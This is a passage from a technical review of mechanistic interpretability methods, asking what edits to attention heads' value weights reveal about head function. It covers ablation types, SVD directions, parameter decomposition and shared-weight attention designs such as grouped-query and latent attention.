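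A claim about *content carried* concerns the information in the head's write. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, gave models factual questions with four options, preceded by a passage arguing for a wrong one. They found that a few middle-layer heads, which they named decision heads, strongly influenced the answer. For the main one in Llama 3 8B, they multiplied the average representation of each option's tokens by the head's value-output map. The result had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the head's typical output for that option. The write therefore carries the identity of an option. The option tokens already held that identity, so the head moves it rather than creating it.

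A head's *function* is a rule for where it attends and what it then writes, on untested inputs as well as those in the experiment. Olsson and colleagues, for example, count a head as an induction head only if it passes two tests, one of where it attends and one of whether its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A value edit gives evidence only about the second, so even a perfect result would show only that the head meets half of this definition.

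### Why researchers edit the values

A value edit is appealing because it leaves the head's own attention pattern unchanged, at least on a fixed text. If behaviour changes, the cause must be a change in what the head writes, not in where it attends.

Edits to the query or key weights don't have this property. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) ablates a chosen head by multiplying its query, key, value or output weights by a small number ε. Scaling the query or key weights is a different experiment from scaling the value or output weights. Shrinking the query or key weights pushes every attention score towards zero (if there are no biases), and softmax then spreads attention almost evenly, so the head writes an average over everything available. In the two-dimensional example, attention of 0.8 and 0.2 becomes 0.5 and 0.5, and the write changes only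 from 1.8(1, −1) to 1.5(1, −1). Shrinking the value weights instead keeps the attention at 0.8 and 0.2 and reduces the write almost to zero.

If editing a head's query weights makes the model's behaviour worse, it matters where the head attends. The same result from editing the value weights means that the head's output matters, which could be true even of a head that attends evenly to every position.

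However, heads in later layers can still change where they attend. In a 2022 study that included more than 50,000 head ablations, Olsson and colleagues dealt with this by running two kinds of ablation. In a full ablation, they set a head's output to zero and let all later computations change as a result. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they also fixed every head's attention pattern to its pattern in the intact run, so the missing output could affect later heads only through their values.

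In the induction example, if the experimenter removes the previous-token head with pattern-preserving ablation, copying should survive, because the induction head's pattern comes from the intact run and it still attends to "sat". If the experimenter removes the induction head, copying fails. Full ablation would implicate both heads. Pattern-preserving ablation therefore separates the head that supplies the copied content from the head that helps a later head find it, and the fifth premise depends on this distinction. The drawback is that the model runs on a combination of patterns and values that it might never produce by itself.

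The choice of method doesn't always matter. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) got similar results with both methods and reported the pattern-preserving ones. The pattern-preserving method also didn't settle whether induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for this strong and causal in small models but medium in large ones, where it rests on correlations and the plausibility of the mechanism.

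One can also restrict each half of a head to what a hypothesis says it should do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) did this for one head in GPT-2, head 7 in layer 10. The hypothesis was that the head attends to earlier tokens that the model is already predicting and makes them less likely. The experimenters tested it with two partial ablations:

- On the value-output side, they kept only the part of each token's contribution that lowers that token's own logit.
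- On the query-key side, they replaced the contributions of all tokens with averages, except for the tokens that the model was predicting most strongly.

Applying both edits leaves a head that does only what the hypothesis describes. If performance stays about the same, the hypothesis accounts for most of what the head contributes. This is a better test of function than zeroing the value weights, because it can fail even when the head is important.

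### Splitting an effect between attention and values

With two runs on different texts, an experimenter can patch either half of a head separately. A pattern-only patch takes the attention weights from one run and keeps the values of the other. A value-only patch does the reverse. Write A_j and v_j for the attention weights and value vectors at a given position in the first run, and A_j′ and v_j′ for those in the second. The change in the averaged value is

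Σ_j A_j′ v_j′ − Σ_j A_j v_j = Σ_j (A_j′ − A_j) v_j + Σ_j A_j (v_j′ − v_j) + Σ_j (A_j′ − A_j)(v_j′ − v_j)

A pattern-only patch captures the first term on the right, a value-only patch captures the second, and neither captures the third.

The third term can be the whole effect. Suppose that a head attends only to the first position in one run and only to the second position in the other. The value at the first position is 0 in both runs, while the value at the second position rises from 0 to 3, so the head's average also rises from 0 to 3. Patching only the pattern gives 0, because the head now attends to the second position but the value there is still 0. Patching only the values also gives 0, because the head still attends to the first position, where the value is 0 in both runs. These two null results would suggest that the head plays no part, although it accounts for the whole effect.

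Li and colleagues ran such a split on heads they had already selected for the count effect. They intervened on activations, and only at the final position of the prompt. The scores below measure how well each patch reproduced the effect of changing the count. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and overshooting lowers the score.

| Order of the symbols | Heads patched | Value-output only | Pattern only |
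|---|---|---|---|
| All copies of the counted symbol first | 1 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Alternating, with the excess at the end | 3 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Random | 3 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| All copies of the counted symbol last | 3 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

In three of the four orderings, most of the effect came through what the heads wrote. When the counted symbol came last, attention mattered slightly more. The balance changed with the order of the symbols, even though the model was the same and the task nearly so, so it would be a mistake to say that the count effect generally comes through values.

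The paper says that these scores do not decompose the effect, and the table supports this, since the two scores sum to 1.23 in the top row and 1.33 in the bottom row. The last two rows are harder to interpret because, in those orderings, the first three heads that the search selected scored only 0.64 (random) and 0.40 (counted symbol last) when the researchers patched the heads' whole writes. It would be odd for patching only the attention or only the values to score higher than patching the whole write. Either the three heads in the table are not the first three selected, or changes in attention and values partly cancel.

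Unlike these patches, an edit to the value weights would change what the heads write at every position. The difference may be small in this case. Li and colleagues removed at most 5.9% of the count effect when they ablated the same heads only at the symbol positions, so a weight edit would probably also have most of its effect at the final position.

Sun and colleagues got the opposite result for persuasion. They took 277 pairs of prompts in which the persuasive passage made Llama 3 8B switch to the wrong answer, and patched the main decision head with activations from a run without the passage. Patching the head's entire output raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average, and patching only its attention pattern raised it by nearly as much, 42.10 points. In the other three models, patching only the attention pattern of a single decision head raised it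 by between 19.93 and 56.87 points.

They also tried to steer the answer directly. They fitted a direction in the input to the head's key weights that predicts which option the head will attend to. They then removed that direction from all the visible keys and added a large amount of it to the key at the end of one chosen option. On the factual questions, this made Llama 3 switch to the chosen option in 40.95% of the cases where it had preferred another. Steering the value at the same position, with attention held fixed, switched the answer in 0.00% of them. They repeated the comparison on a task about choosing web sources and in three more models. Across all eight combinations of model and task, steering the key switched between 40.95% and 86.02% of cases, while steering only the value always switched 0.00%.

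The zero result covers only one direction. Sun and colleagues fitted that direction to predict attention, so there is no particular reason to expect the value weights to use it. Other changes to the head's output do affect the answer. The output distinguishes the four options within a three-dimensional subspace, and patching only that subspace recovered a substantial share of the correct answers. The values still copy the chosen option forward.

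This case shows how the argument from a value-weight edit can mislead. The decision head copies whichever option it attends to, and persuasion mostly changes which one that is. Zeroing the head's value weights would have stopped it from passing on the identity of any option, and the model would probably have given different answers to the persuasive prompts. Someone who ran no other tests could easily have concluded that the head weighs the evidence in the passage, or that persuasion corrupts what the head writes. Sun and colleagues made the models more resistant by adding a small learned correction to the decision heads' keys. On held-out factual questions, this raised accuracy under persuasion by 12.30 to 41.27 percentage points, depending on the model.

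The two studies varied different things, so their results do not really conflict. When the counted symbol comes first, raising its count from 50 to 150 replaces the symbols at 100 of the 200 positions, so a head whose attention stayed the same would still collect different values. In the persuasion experiment, the four options are the same and in the same order with or without the passage, so a head that copies one of them can change its output only by attending to a different one. The result of a split therefore depends on how the two texts differ as well as on the head. This can't be the full explanation, because 100 symbols also change when the counted symbol comes last, and the pattern-only patch did better in that case.

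### Whether value-output maps are enough

A more demanding test is to drop the attention patterns and see whether the value-output maps alone can reproduce an effect. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tried this with task vectors in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. Adding a task vector to the residual stream makes a model perform a task, such as naming the capital of a given country, without any examples in the prompt. The researchers trained each vector θ directly, adjusting it until the model gave the right answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vectors at the last token in a middle layer brought average accuracy across seven tasks to 83.49%.

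The residual stream carries θ forward, so every later head receives it as part of its input. By the equation for a head's write, a head that attends to the last position with weight A adds A θ W_V W_O, ignoring normalisation. Yang and colleagues left out the attention weights and added up what all the later heads would write for θ:

θ_OV = Σ_h θ W_V^h W_O^h

They rescaled this sum to the length of θ and added it to the stream at the same layer in place of θ. They also added θ itself at the final layer, which made almost no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reconstructed vector restored much of the gain in accuracy. A similar reconstruction from the MLP layers restored far less, and combining the two was no better than using the heads alone.

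The researchers repeated the test in seven more models. It worked in four of them (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B) and failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. Size doesn't explain the split, since the test worked in Llama 3.2 3B but failed in Llama 3 70B.

Even the successes are hard to interpret. The sum gives equal weight to a head that attends strongly to the last position and one that does not attend to it. It also enters the stream before any of the heads whose writes it approximates, so those heads then process it again. When Yang and colleagues tried the more realistic method of adding each layer's share of the sum at that layer, they recovered less accuracy. They attribute this to differences in the scale of the stream between layers. A success would also be weaker evidence if θ_OV pointed in nearly the same direction as θ, because the maps would then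 have changed the direction of θ very little.

Heads still mattered in those three models, despite the failures. In every model, Yang and colleagues also ablated the 10% of later heads with the highest gradient-based influence scores, and this weakened the task vector's effect far more than ablating the same number of random heads. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 70B, then, the task vector depended on particular heads, but the sum of the heads' value-output maps could not reproduce its effect.

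## Editing one direction within a head

Zeroing a head's value weights removes all of the head's functions at once, and if other heads share one of those functions, the model may still perform it. A narrower edit changes only one direction in what the head reads and writes. This can separate the head's functions from one another, but the researcher has to choose the direction, and the model may not use a direction that looks meaningful.

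### Heads with several jobs and jobs with several heads

Kadem and Zheng cite a four-layer transformer in which one head does different things depending on the context. They suggest that heads in larger models each have more functions, which would make whole-head ablations hardest to interpret in the models that matter most. Even a head with an obvious main function can have others. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed, the head that attends most to the previous token gives it only about 60% of its attention, and it also helps the model attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks.

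A single job can also span several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks attention layers into simpler units, each of which attends between certain kinds of token and has its own narrow read and write. About 25% of the learned units span several heads. Induction, however, is mostly implemented by a single head, and the paper leaves open why some units each have their own head.

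Heads that do the same job may also depend on each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a model whose heads put about 80% of their attention on the correct token. Sharpening one head's attention often made the model worse when the other heads were active. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns attention rather than values, but it suggests that judging an edit to one head requires considering what the others do.

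### Singular vectors of the value-output map

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For a head's value-output map, it gives

W_V W_O = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + … + σ_d u_d v_dᵀ

The u vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v vectors. The numbers σ, called singular values, are never negative and run from largest to smallest. A 64-dimensional head has at most 64 pieces. Leaving out the constant term from the value bias, the head writes

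Σ_k σ_k (x̄_i u_k) v_kᵀ

So u_k is a read direction and v_k is the matching write direction. Each piece takes the component of the average input x̄_i along u_k, multiplies it by σ_k, and writes that multiple of v_k.

To multiply piece k by a number c, one adds this to the value weights:

D = (c − 1) u_k u_kᵀ W_V

Since u_kᵀ W_V W_O = σ_k v_kᵀ, the head's write changes by (c − 1) σ_k (x̄_i u_k) v_kᵀ. Setting c to zero deletes the piece, which is the same as removing the direction u_k from what the head reads. No other piece writes along v_k, so after the deletion the part of the write that depends on the text has no component along v_k. If the edit removed an arbitrary direction instead of a singular vector, other inputs could still produce some of the same write.

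The decomposition depends only on the product W_V W_O, so the choice of value coordinates doesn't affect it. However, folding layer normalisation's scale γ into the value weights changes the singular vectors, so deleting a head's "first singular direction" can be a different edit in folded and unfolded weights.

A large singular value means the head would respond strongly to an input along u_k, but real inputs may have very little in that direction. Suppose a head has singular values 3 and 1, and its average input has components of 0.1 along u_1 and 2 along u_2. The first piece writes 0.3 and the second writes 2, so deleting the piece with the smaller singular value removes most of the output.

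Researchers often guess what a piece does by multiplying its write direction v_k by the unembedding matrix W_U. The product v_kᵀ W_U has one score for each vocabulary entry, and the highest-scoring tokens often share a theme. Flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the piece unchanged, so the choice of which end of the direction is positive is arbitrary, and each end can promote its own set of words.

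Researchers were already interpreting and editing individual directions within heads in 2022. In a late head of GPT-2 medium, one direction promoted words about fire. Deleting it made "fire" much less likely after a prompt that called for the word, while deleting the head's other directions had less effect. Deleting a direction associated with ice made "fire" more likely. But removing a single direction rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Labelling by hand and by GPT-3 suggested that roughly 70 to 80% of the leading directions in MLP weights had a recognisable theme, but the evidence for heads was limited to examples.

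### Deleting one direction in the name-prediction heads

A list of related words shows what a piece could promote, but not what later layers do with its output, which may have nothing to do with promoting words directly. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for directions through which one head in GPT-2 small influences another.

They started from a task that earlier work had already mapped. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three kinds of head are involved:

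1. A duplicate-token head in layer 3 registers that "John" has occurred before.
2. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read this signal and write to the residual stream at the final position.
3. A mover head in layer 9 uses the result in its query, attends less to "John", and copies "Mary".

The inhibition heads thus affect the answer by changing where a later head attends. To see whether the weights alone reveal this link, Merullo and colleagues used a composition score from Elhage and colleagues,

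‖W_1 W_2‖ / (‖W_1‖ ‖W_2‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. Here W_1 is the value-output map of the earlier head and W_2 is the product of the later head's query and key weights. A high score means that the first head tends to write where the second one reads. With whole matrices, the score was no use: pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. With one singular piece at a time in place of W_1, a few pieces stood out. In head 6 of layer 8, one piece scored five standard deviations above that head's average.

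They then set the singular value of the highest-scoring piece to zero and split the resulting matrix back into value and output weights. They measured the effect with what they call the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting one piece from one head generally lowered this score by 7 to 14%, but in head 3 of layer 7 the deletion had little effect by itself.

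These changes are small, perhaps because the other three inhibition heads were still intact. The reverse experiment better shows how much the pieces contribute. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring of the 64 pieces in each inhibition head, the inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so over 40% of the effect remained. When they instead kept the piece with the largest singular value, which is the direction each head responds to most strongly, the score fell to 0.04.

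Deleting a piece shows that it matters, but not what information it carries. Merullo and colleagues tested this by replacing the whole output of head 10 in layer 8 with a multiple of one write direction. Scaling the vector one way made the mover head avoid whichever name came first in the text, and scaling it the other way made it avoid whichever came second. The direction therefore carries a name's position rather than its identity. This experiment changed activations, not weights. The weight edit could not have distinguished position from identity, because removing either would make the model worse at avoiding "John".

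Changing one direction during a run can mislead, since the change may push the model through a pathway it doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by patching the inhibition directions between pairs of minimally different prompts. The patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference between the names and switched the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that earlier researchers had fitted to switch the answer did only somewhat better, at 111.5% and 45.1%. The result seems less likely to be an artefact because the directions in *Talking Heads* came from the weights and nobody had tuned them to produce this effect.

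The same directions affect a different task. The model reads a list of objects, then the same list shuffled and with one missing, and has to name the missing object. Setting three inhibition pieces according to the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64% to 86%. This shows that the directions can select an item from a list even when the items aren't names. It doesn't show that the experimenters taught the model to solve the task, because they used the correct answer to choose the setting.

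Merullo and colleagues also took the main piece of an inhibition head from the trained Pythia-160M, another small model, and added it to the same head at earlier stages of training. This made the model better at inhibition at those stages, and subtracting the piece made it worse.

The method found no outstanding directions linking a previous-token head to an induction head, so the copying example used so far may have no single direction to edit. A strong link in the weights also doesn't guarantee an effect on the task. One piece of head 3 in layer 8 has a high composition score with the mover head, but deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. That piece may well have an effect on other texts.

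### Which directions a task needs

Merullo and colleagues relied on knowing which heads interact. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead used an optimiser to choose directions throughout GPT-2 small. They decomposed the query-key and value-output maps of every head, along with the MLP weights, into directions and gave each one a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while using as few directions as possible.

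A direction with a mask of 0 in a value-output map stays in place, but its input comes from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, such as one about a man instead of a woman. A low mask therefore means only that the direction can lose the information that distinguishes the two prompts, not that one could delete the direction without harm.

They tested name prediction and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" and should choose a number above 14. In the pronoun task, it completes sentences such as "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't". The table gives the share of directions the masks removed and the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's probabilities are from the original's, and is zero when they are identical.

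| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy (masked / full) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name prediction | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

A small share of the directions is enough to produce most of the performance on pronouns, and somewhat less of it on names. The low exact-match score for greater-than is harder to judge, because many years are acceptable answers. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the chosen directions did much better than the same number of directions with the largest singular values, which agrees with the result from the inhibition heads.

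Their most detailed example of a head with several functions is head 6 in layer 9, which earlier work had described as copying names. One of its directions separates names from actions, another picks out names, and a third responds to the first token of the text. But these directions are in the query-key map and help determine where the head attends, so no edit to its value weights would remove them.

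The value-output directions for pronouns are more relevant here. In head 7 of layer 9, the first direction promotes "their" and "they" and the second promotes "his" and "he". In head 9 of layer 10, the first two directions promote "her" and "she". The first direction in head 7 of layer 11 looks like one of the clearest in the whole model, but its mask was almost exactly zero. Its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her", and its singular value is 22.07, more than twice that of any other pronoun direction that Ahmad and colleagues list.

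This is because the direction reads nearly the same amount in both kinds of prompt, on average 0.755 when the answer is "he" and 0.774 when it is "she". Multiplying by the singular value gives writes of 16.7 and 17.1, a difference of 0.4, compared with about 8.5 for the first direction in head 9 of layer 10. The direction in layer 11 promotes feminine words about equally regardless of the text, so it can't help the model choose between pronouns.

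The model may still use this direction. Deleting it from the value weights would remove a write of length 17 from each of these prompts. Later components may have adapted to that constant write, and without it the model might favour "he" far too often. If so, pronoun predictions would change greatly, and an experimenter who had seen the list of feminine words but not the mask results would probably conclude, wrongly, that the head detects women.

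To test the directions with high masks, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each direction's reading on prompts about men with its average over prompts about women, and vice versa. No single weight edit could do the same, because the replacement depends on the kind of prompt. They added the resulting change to the residual stream after the last layer, so it could not affect any head or MLP. They also tried multiplying the change by a constant.

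| Size of the change | "he" predictions that became "she" | "she" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

Only the amplified interventions flip the pronoun with perfect accuracy, although *Beyond Components* describes the interventions in general as doing so. The results at normal size tell us more about what the model does by itself. Before the swap, the logit difference favoured the correct pronoun by 2.53 on prompts about men and 2.84 on prompts about women. If these directions carried all the relevant information, swapping their readings should have roughly reversed those preferences. The swap produced about two thirds of that shift for men and one third for women. The directions therefore contribute to the choice of pronoun, but much of the information must reach the output in other ways.

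There is also a problem with treating singular directions as natural units. When two singular values are equal, rotating the two read directions within their plane, and the write directions to match, gives another valid decomposition of the same matrix. When the values are close, a small change in the weights can cause a large rotation. In GPT-2 small, the "they" and "he" directions in head 7 of layer 9 have distinct word lists, but their singular values are close, at 9.23 and 8.87. If further training made each direction also write 0.18 along the other's write direction, about 2% of either singular value, the singular vectors would rotate by 22.5 degrees and each would mix the two pronouns.

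*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) decomposes a head's outputs on a set of texts instead of its weights. The leading directions are the ones along which the output varies most, which avoids directions that the inputs never reach. But a head's output may vary mainly with the wording of a prompt, so the paper checks whether the leading directions change when only superficial features do, and flags any that change as nuisance directions.

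### Pieces chosen by their effect on the model

Singular vectors of the weights must be perpendicular, their number cannot exceed the rank of the matrix, and each belongs to one head. They are computed without regard to how the rest of the model uses them. Parameter decomposition drops these restrictions and selects pieces of the weights by how removing them affects the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to every weight matrix in their model except the embedding and unembedding.

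They write each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. For the value weights of a whole layer, with all the heads side by side, a subcomponent has the form p qᵀ. The vector p is a read direction in the residual stream, and q has entries for the value coordinates of every head. If q^h is the part of q that belongs to head h, removing the subcomponent changes the layer's output by

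−Σ_h (x̄_i^h p) (q^h)ᵀ W_O^h

Every head uses the same read direction p, but each applies it to the positions it attends to and writes the result through its own output weights. A single edit can therefore remove one kind of information from several heads at once.

Training has to find subcomponents that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A second network predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent at each position, a number from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent there should not change the model's output.

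It is not enough to remove all the unimportant subcomponents together and check that the output stays the same. Suppose that one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the logit a lot. Anyone who wants to edit a single piece of a model needs to know about such cases. The training therefore removes unimportant subcomponents in random combinations, and also in adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. (Removing a subcomponent still means setting its contribution to zero, so the method does not escape the choice of a baseline value.)

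The decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each position. When the unimportant ones were randomly removed, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. So the decomposition captures much of what the model does but misses many of the finer details the model learned later.

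The weights suggest that attention subcomponents span several heads. In the second attention layer, every query and key subcomponent had some weight in more than one head, and the value and output subcomponents seemed to as well. Weight in a head is only weak evidence that a subcomponent does anything there, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ran an ablation. Removing one query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other made no visible difference. Several heads therefore share one operation for attending to the previous token, at least on the query side.

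It is less clear whether these heads also carry the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' value-output maps read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The read subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, and the write subspaces about as much or slightly more. This weakly suggests that each head collects different information from the previous token. If so, deleting a direction from one head's value weights would remove part of what the group carries, and the other heads could not fully replace it. But the differences from random matrices are very small, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not test this idea by editing the value weights.

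One example shows most clearly why adversarial removal is needed. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without adversarial removals for the smallest set of subcomponents that would produce "her" found six. One of them, in the value weights, detects at "princess" that the person is female, and another, in the output weights, writes this at "lost". With only these six active, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But the six are not a complete explanation, because an optimiser free to choose which of the other subcomponents to leave in could push the probability below 0.0005.

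A search with adversarial removals kept 150 subcomponents, and even then an optimiser could lower the probability to 0.443. The six are part of the mechanism, since removing the output subcomponent from the full model changes its top prediction to "his", but they are far from all of it. Many of the other 144 suppress competing predictions, and a search for subcomponents sufficient to produce "her" will tend to miss them.

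The full decomposition has the same weakness on a larger scale. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original model when an optimiser removed only subcomponents with low causal importance. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. By then the model's predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones, so the model needs some combinations of subcomponents that were rated unimportant.

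They argue against aiming for perfect robustness, because an optimiser can add up tiny amounts of interference from thousands of idle pieces, and a description that included all of them would no longer be simple. They suggest requiring only enough robustness to cover the edits people actually want to make. That seems reasonable for removing a handful of subcomponents, since such an edit is very unlikely to hit the worst combination. It is less adequate for claiming that a value subcomponent plays no part in a behaviour, because whether a subcomponent is unimportant depends on which others have been removed.

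Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one subcomponent of an MLP layer by hand so that the model completes emoticons with a surprised face. It remains to be tested whether one can rewrite a value subcomponent as predictably when several heads apply it to different positions.

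## Effects of an edit outside its target

In many recent models, several attention heads share the same value weights, so the argument's first premise, that the edit changes only what one head writes, is false. The premise holds in models where each head has its own value weights. Even then, the head applies the edited weights at every position of every text, including many that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study.

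### One edit, several heads

The open model Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 sets of key and value weights, according to *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), so each set serves seven heads. This sharing, called grouped-query attention, saves memory because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

Suppose the two-dimensional head from the earlier examples shares its value weights, the column (2, 1), with a second head. The inputs at the two positions are again (1, 0) and (0, 1).

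```
                     ┌→ head 1: attention (0.8, 0.2) → output weights (1, −1)
inputs → shared W_V ─┤
                     └→ head 2: attention (0.1, 0.9) → output weights (1, 1)
```

Setting the first entry of W_V to zero reduces head 1's write from 1.8(1, −1) to 0.2(1, −1), and head 2's from 1.1(1, 1) to 0.9(1, 1). On a text where the two attention patterns are swapped, head 1 loses only 0.2(1, −1) and head 2 loses 1.6(1, 1). The logits of tokens A and B then fall by 1.8 and 1.4, but their difference falls by only 0.4. An experimenter who reports only the logit difference would miss most of the edit's effect.

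The same ambiguity affects activation experiments. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) changed a language model's stored values without changing its keys, and traced much of the effect in layer 33 to query head 26. Other heads in the same group also changed, and the paper did not test all of them individually. Restoring only head 26's output changed the model's answer from 15 in the edited run to 17, so this head doesn't account for the whole effect.

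Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, avoid the problem by leaving key and value weights unchanged. Their method copies one component's weights from a fine-tuned model into its base model. For an attention head, they copy only the query weights and the head's slice of the output weights. Replacing shared key or value weights would alter every head that uses them, making it unclear which head caused a change. They use the same rule for Llama 2 13B, although each of its heads has its own value weights.

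This choice has a cost. If fine-tuning changed a head's value weights by ΔV and its output weights by ΔO, its new value-output map is

(W_V + ΔV)(W_O + ΔO) = W_V W_O + W_V ΔO + ΔV W_O + ΔV ΔO

Copying only the output weights gives the first two terms. If a head learned something new mainly through its value weights, the copy would therefore show little of it. The patched head also computes a map that neither model has.

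### Editing the output weights instead

Heads in a group don't share their slices of W_O, so zeroing one slice removes only that head's write. The experiments in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) do the equivalent on activations, setting a head's output to zero just before it reaches W_O. (This is also where a head ablation has to act, according to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026).)

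However, an edit to the output weights can't freely choose which inputs the head responds to. Leaving biases aside, replacing W_O with W_O + E has the same effect on a head as the value-weight edit D only if

W_V E = D W_O

The columns of W_V E are combinations of the columns of W_V. A change to the output weights can therefore match an edit that stops a head from reading a direction u only if u lies in the span of the columns of W_V or the head already ignored u. In the example, the head responds to twice the first input coordinate plus the second whatever its output weights are, so changing them can't make it ignore the first coordinate but keep responding to the second.

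If removing a plural direction from value weights that several heads share disrupts grammatical agreement, repeating the edit in each head's output weights usually won't identify the responsible head. Zeroing each head's slice of the output weights in turn would show which heads matter for agreement, but it would also remove everything else those heads carry.

Singular directions are an exception. Replacing W_O with W_O (I − v_k v_kᵀ) changes the head's value-output map to

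W_V W_O − σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

which deletes exactly one piece of that head's map and does not affect the rest of the group. (If there is a value bias, the edit also removes the part of b_V W_O that points along v_k.) The edits to single singular directions described earlier are therefore still possible for one head at a time in models with grouped-query attention.

*BasisKV* (2026) describes a way of compressing values that has the same division. All heads in a group share an encoder, which can be folded into W_V, and each head has its own decoder, applied after the attention average.

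Activation interventions are less restricted than weight edits, because an experimenter can give each head different values during a run. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, one type of patch changes the values for a single head while keeping its attention weights fixed. To patch keys, the experimenters recompute one head's attention scores without changing those of the three other heads that share the keys.

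Software can also hide the sharing of weights between heads. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) explains that the TransformerLens library makes a separate copy of the shared key and value weights for each query head. An edit to one copy would affect only one head, but the original model generally could not store the result because it has only one W_V per group.

### When keys and values come from the same vector

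Some models compress keys and values together, which can make a value edit either cleaner or much less clean. In multi-head latent attention, introduced with DeepSeek-V2, the model first maps the input at each position to a short vector, called a latent, and then computes both keys and values from it. In the notation used here, and leaving out a separate key that carries position, *Breaking the KV Cache Bottleneck in Looped Transformers with Shared Token Latents* (2026) gives

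c_j = x_j W_D,  key = c_j W_UK,  value = c_j W_UV

Each head has its own part of W_UV. Editing that part changes one head's values and none of the layer's attention patterns, so it is as specific as a value edit in a standard model. Editing W_D changes the keys and values of every head in the layer. Some software leaves no separate value matrix to edit because it multiplies W_UV into the output weights before running the model, a method described in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

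*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) tested the effect of corrupting the latent at one position. The disruption was concentrated within three positions and close to zero beyond about ten. This is reassuring for single-position interventions, but an edit to W_D changes the latent at every position.

Google's Gemma 4 goes further. Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, explains that ten of the 60 layers in the 31-billion-parameter model have no value weights. These are the layers that can attend to the whole text, while the others see only the last 1,024 tokens. In the ten layers, the model computes y_j = x_j W_K and uses it for both purposes:

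value = y_j / rms(y_j),  key = rotate(w ⊙ value)

Here rms is the root mean square of the entries, w is a learned scale for each coordinate, and the rotation encodes position in a quarter of the coordinates. Eight query heads share each key and value.

The usual edits have unexpected effects in these layers. Halving W_K has essentially no effect, because the division by rms(y_j) cancels it. Multiplying W_K by −1 reverses every value and every attention score, so a head attends least to the positions it used to attend to most. Setting W_K to zero removes the values and flattens the attention pattern. Changing only what a head writes requires editing its output weights.

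These layers are also easy to skip by accident. *v_proj does not exist on 5 of the 30 layers*, a post by Claude about fine-tuning a smaller Gemma 4 model, reports that a common software library finds value weights in only 25 of that model's 30 layers and gives no warning about the other five.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention layers that pool several tokens into one compressed entry, which every query head in the layer uses as both key and value. The later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares keys and values across layers, so one edit could affect heads in several layers.

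| Design | Weights edited | What changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | one head's W_V | one head's write |
| Grouped-query attention | a group's W_V | the writes of all heads in the group |
| Multi-head latent attention | one head's part of W_UV | one head's write |
| Multi-head latent attention | W_D | attention and writes of all heads in the layer |
| Gemma 4, whole-text layers | one shared part of W_K | attention and writes of eight heads |
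| DeepSeek-V4, compressed entries | the shared key-value weights | attention and writes of all heads in the layer |

### The first token in every text

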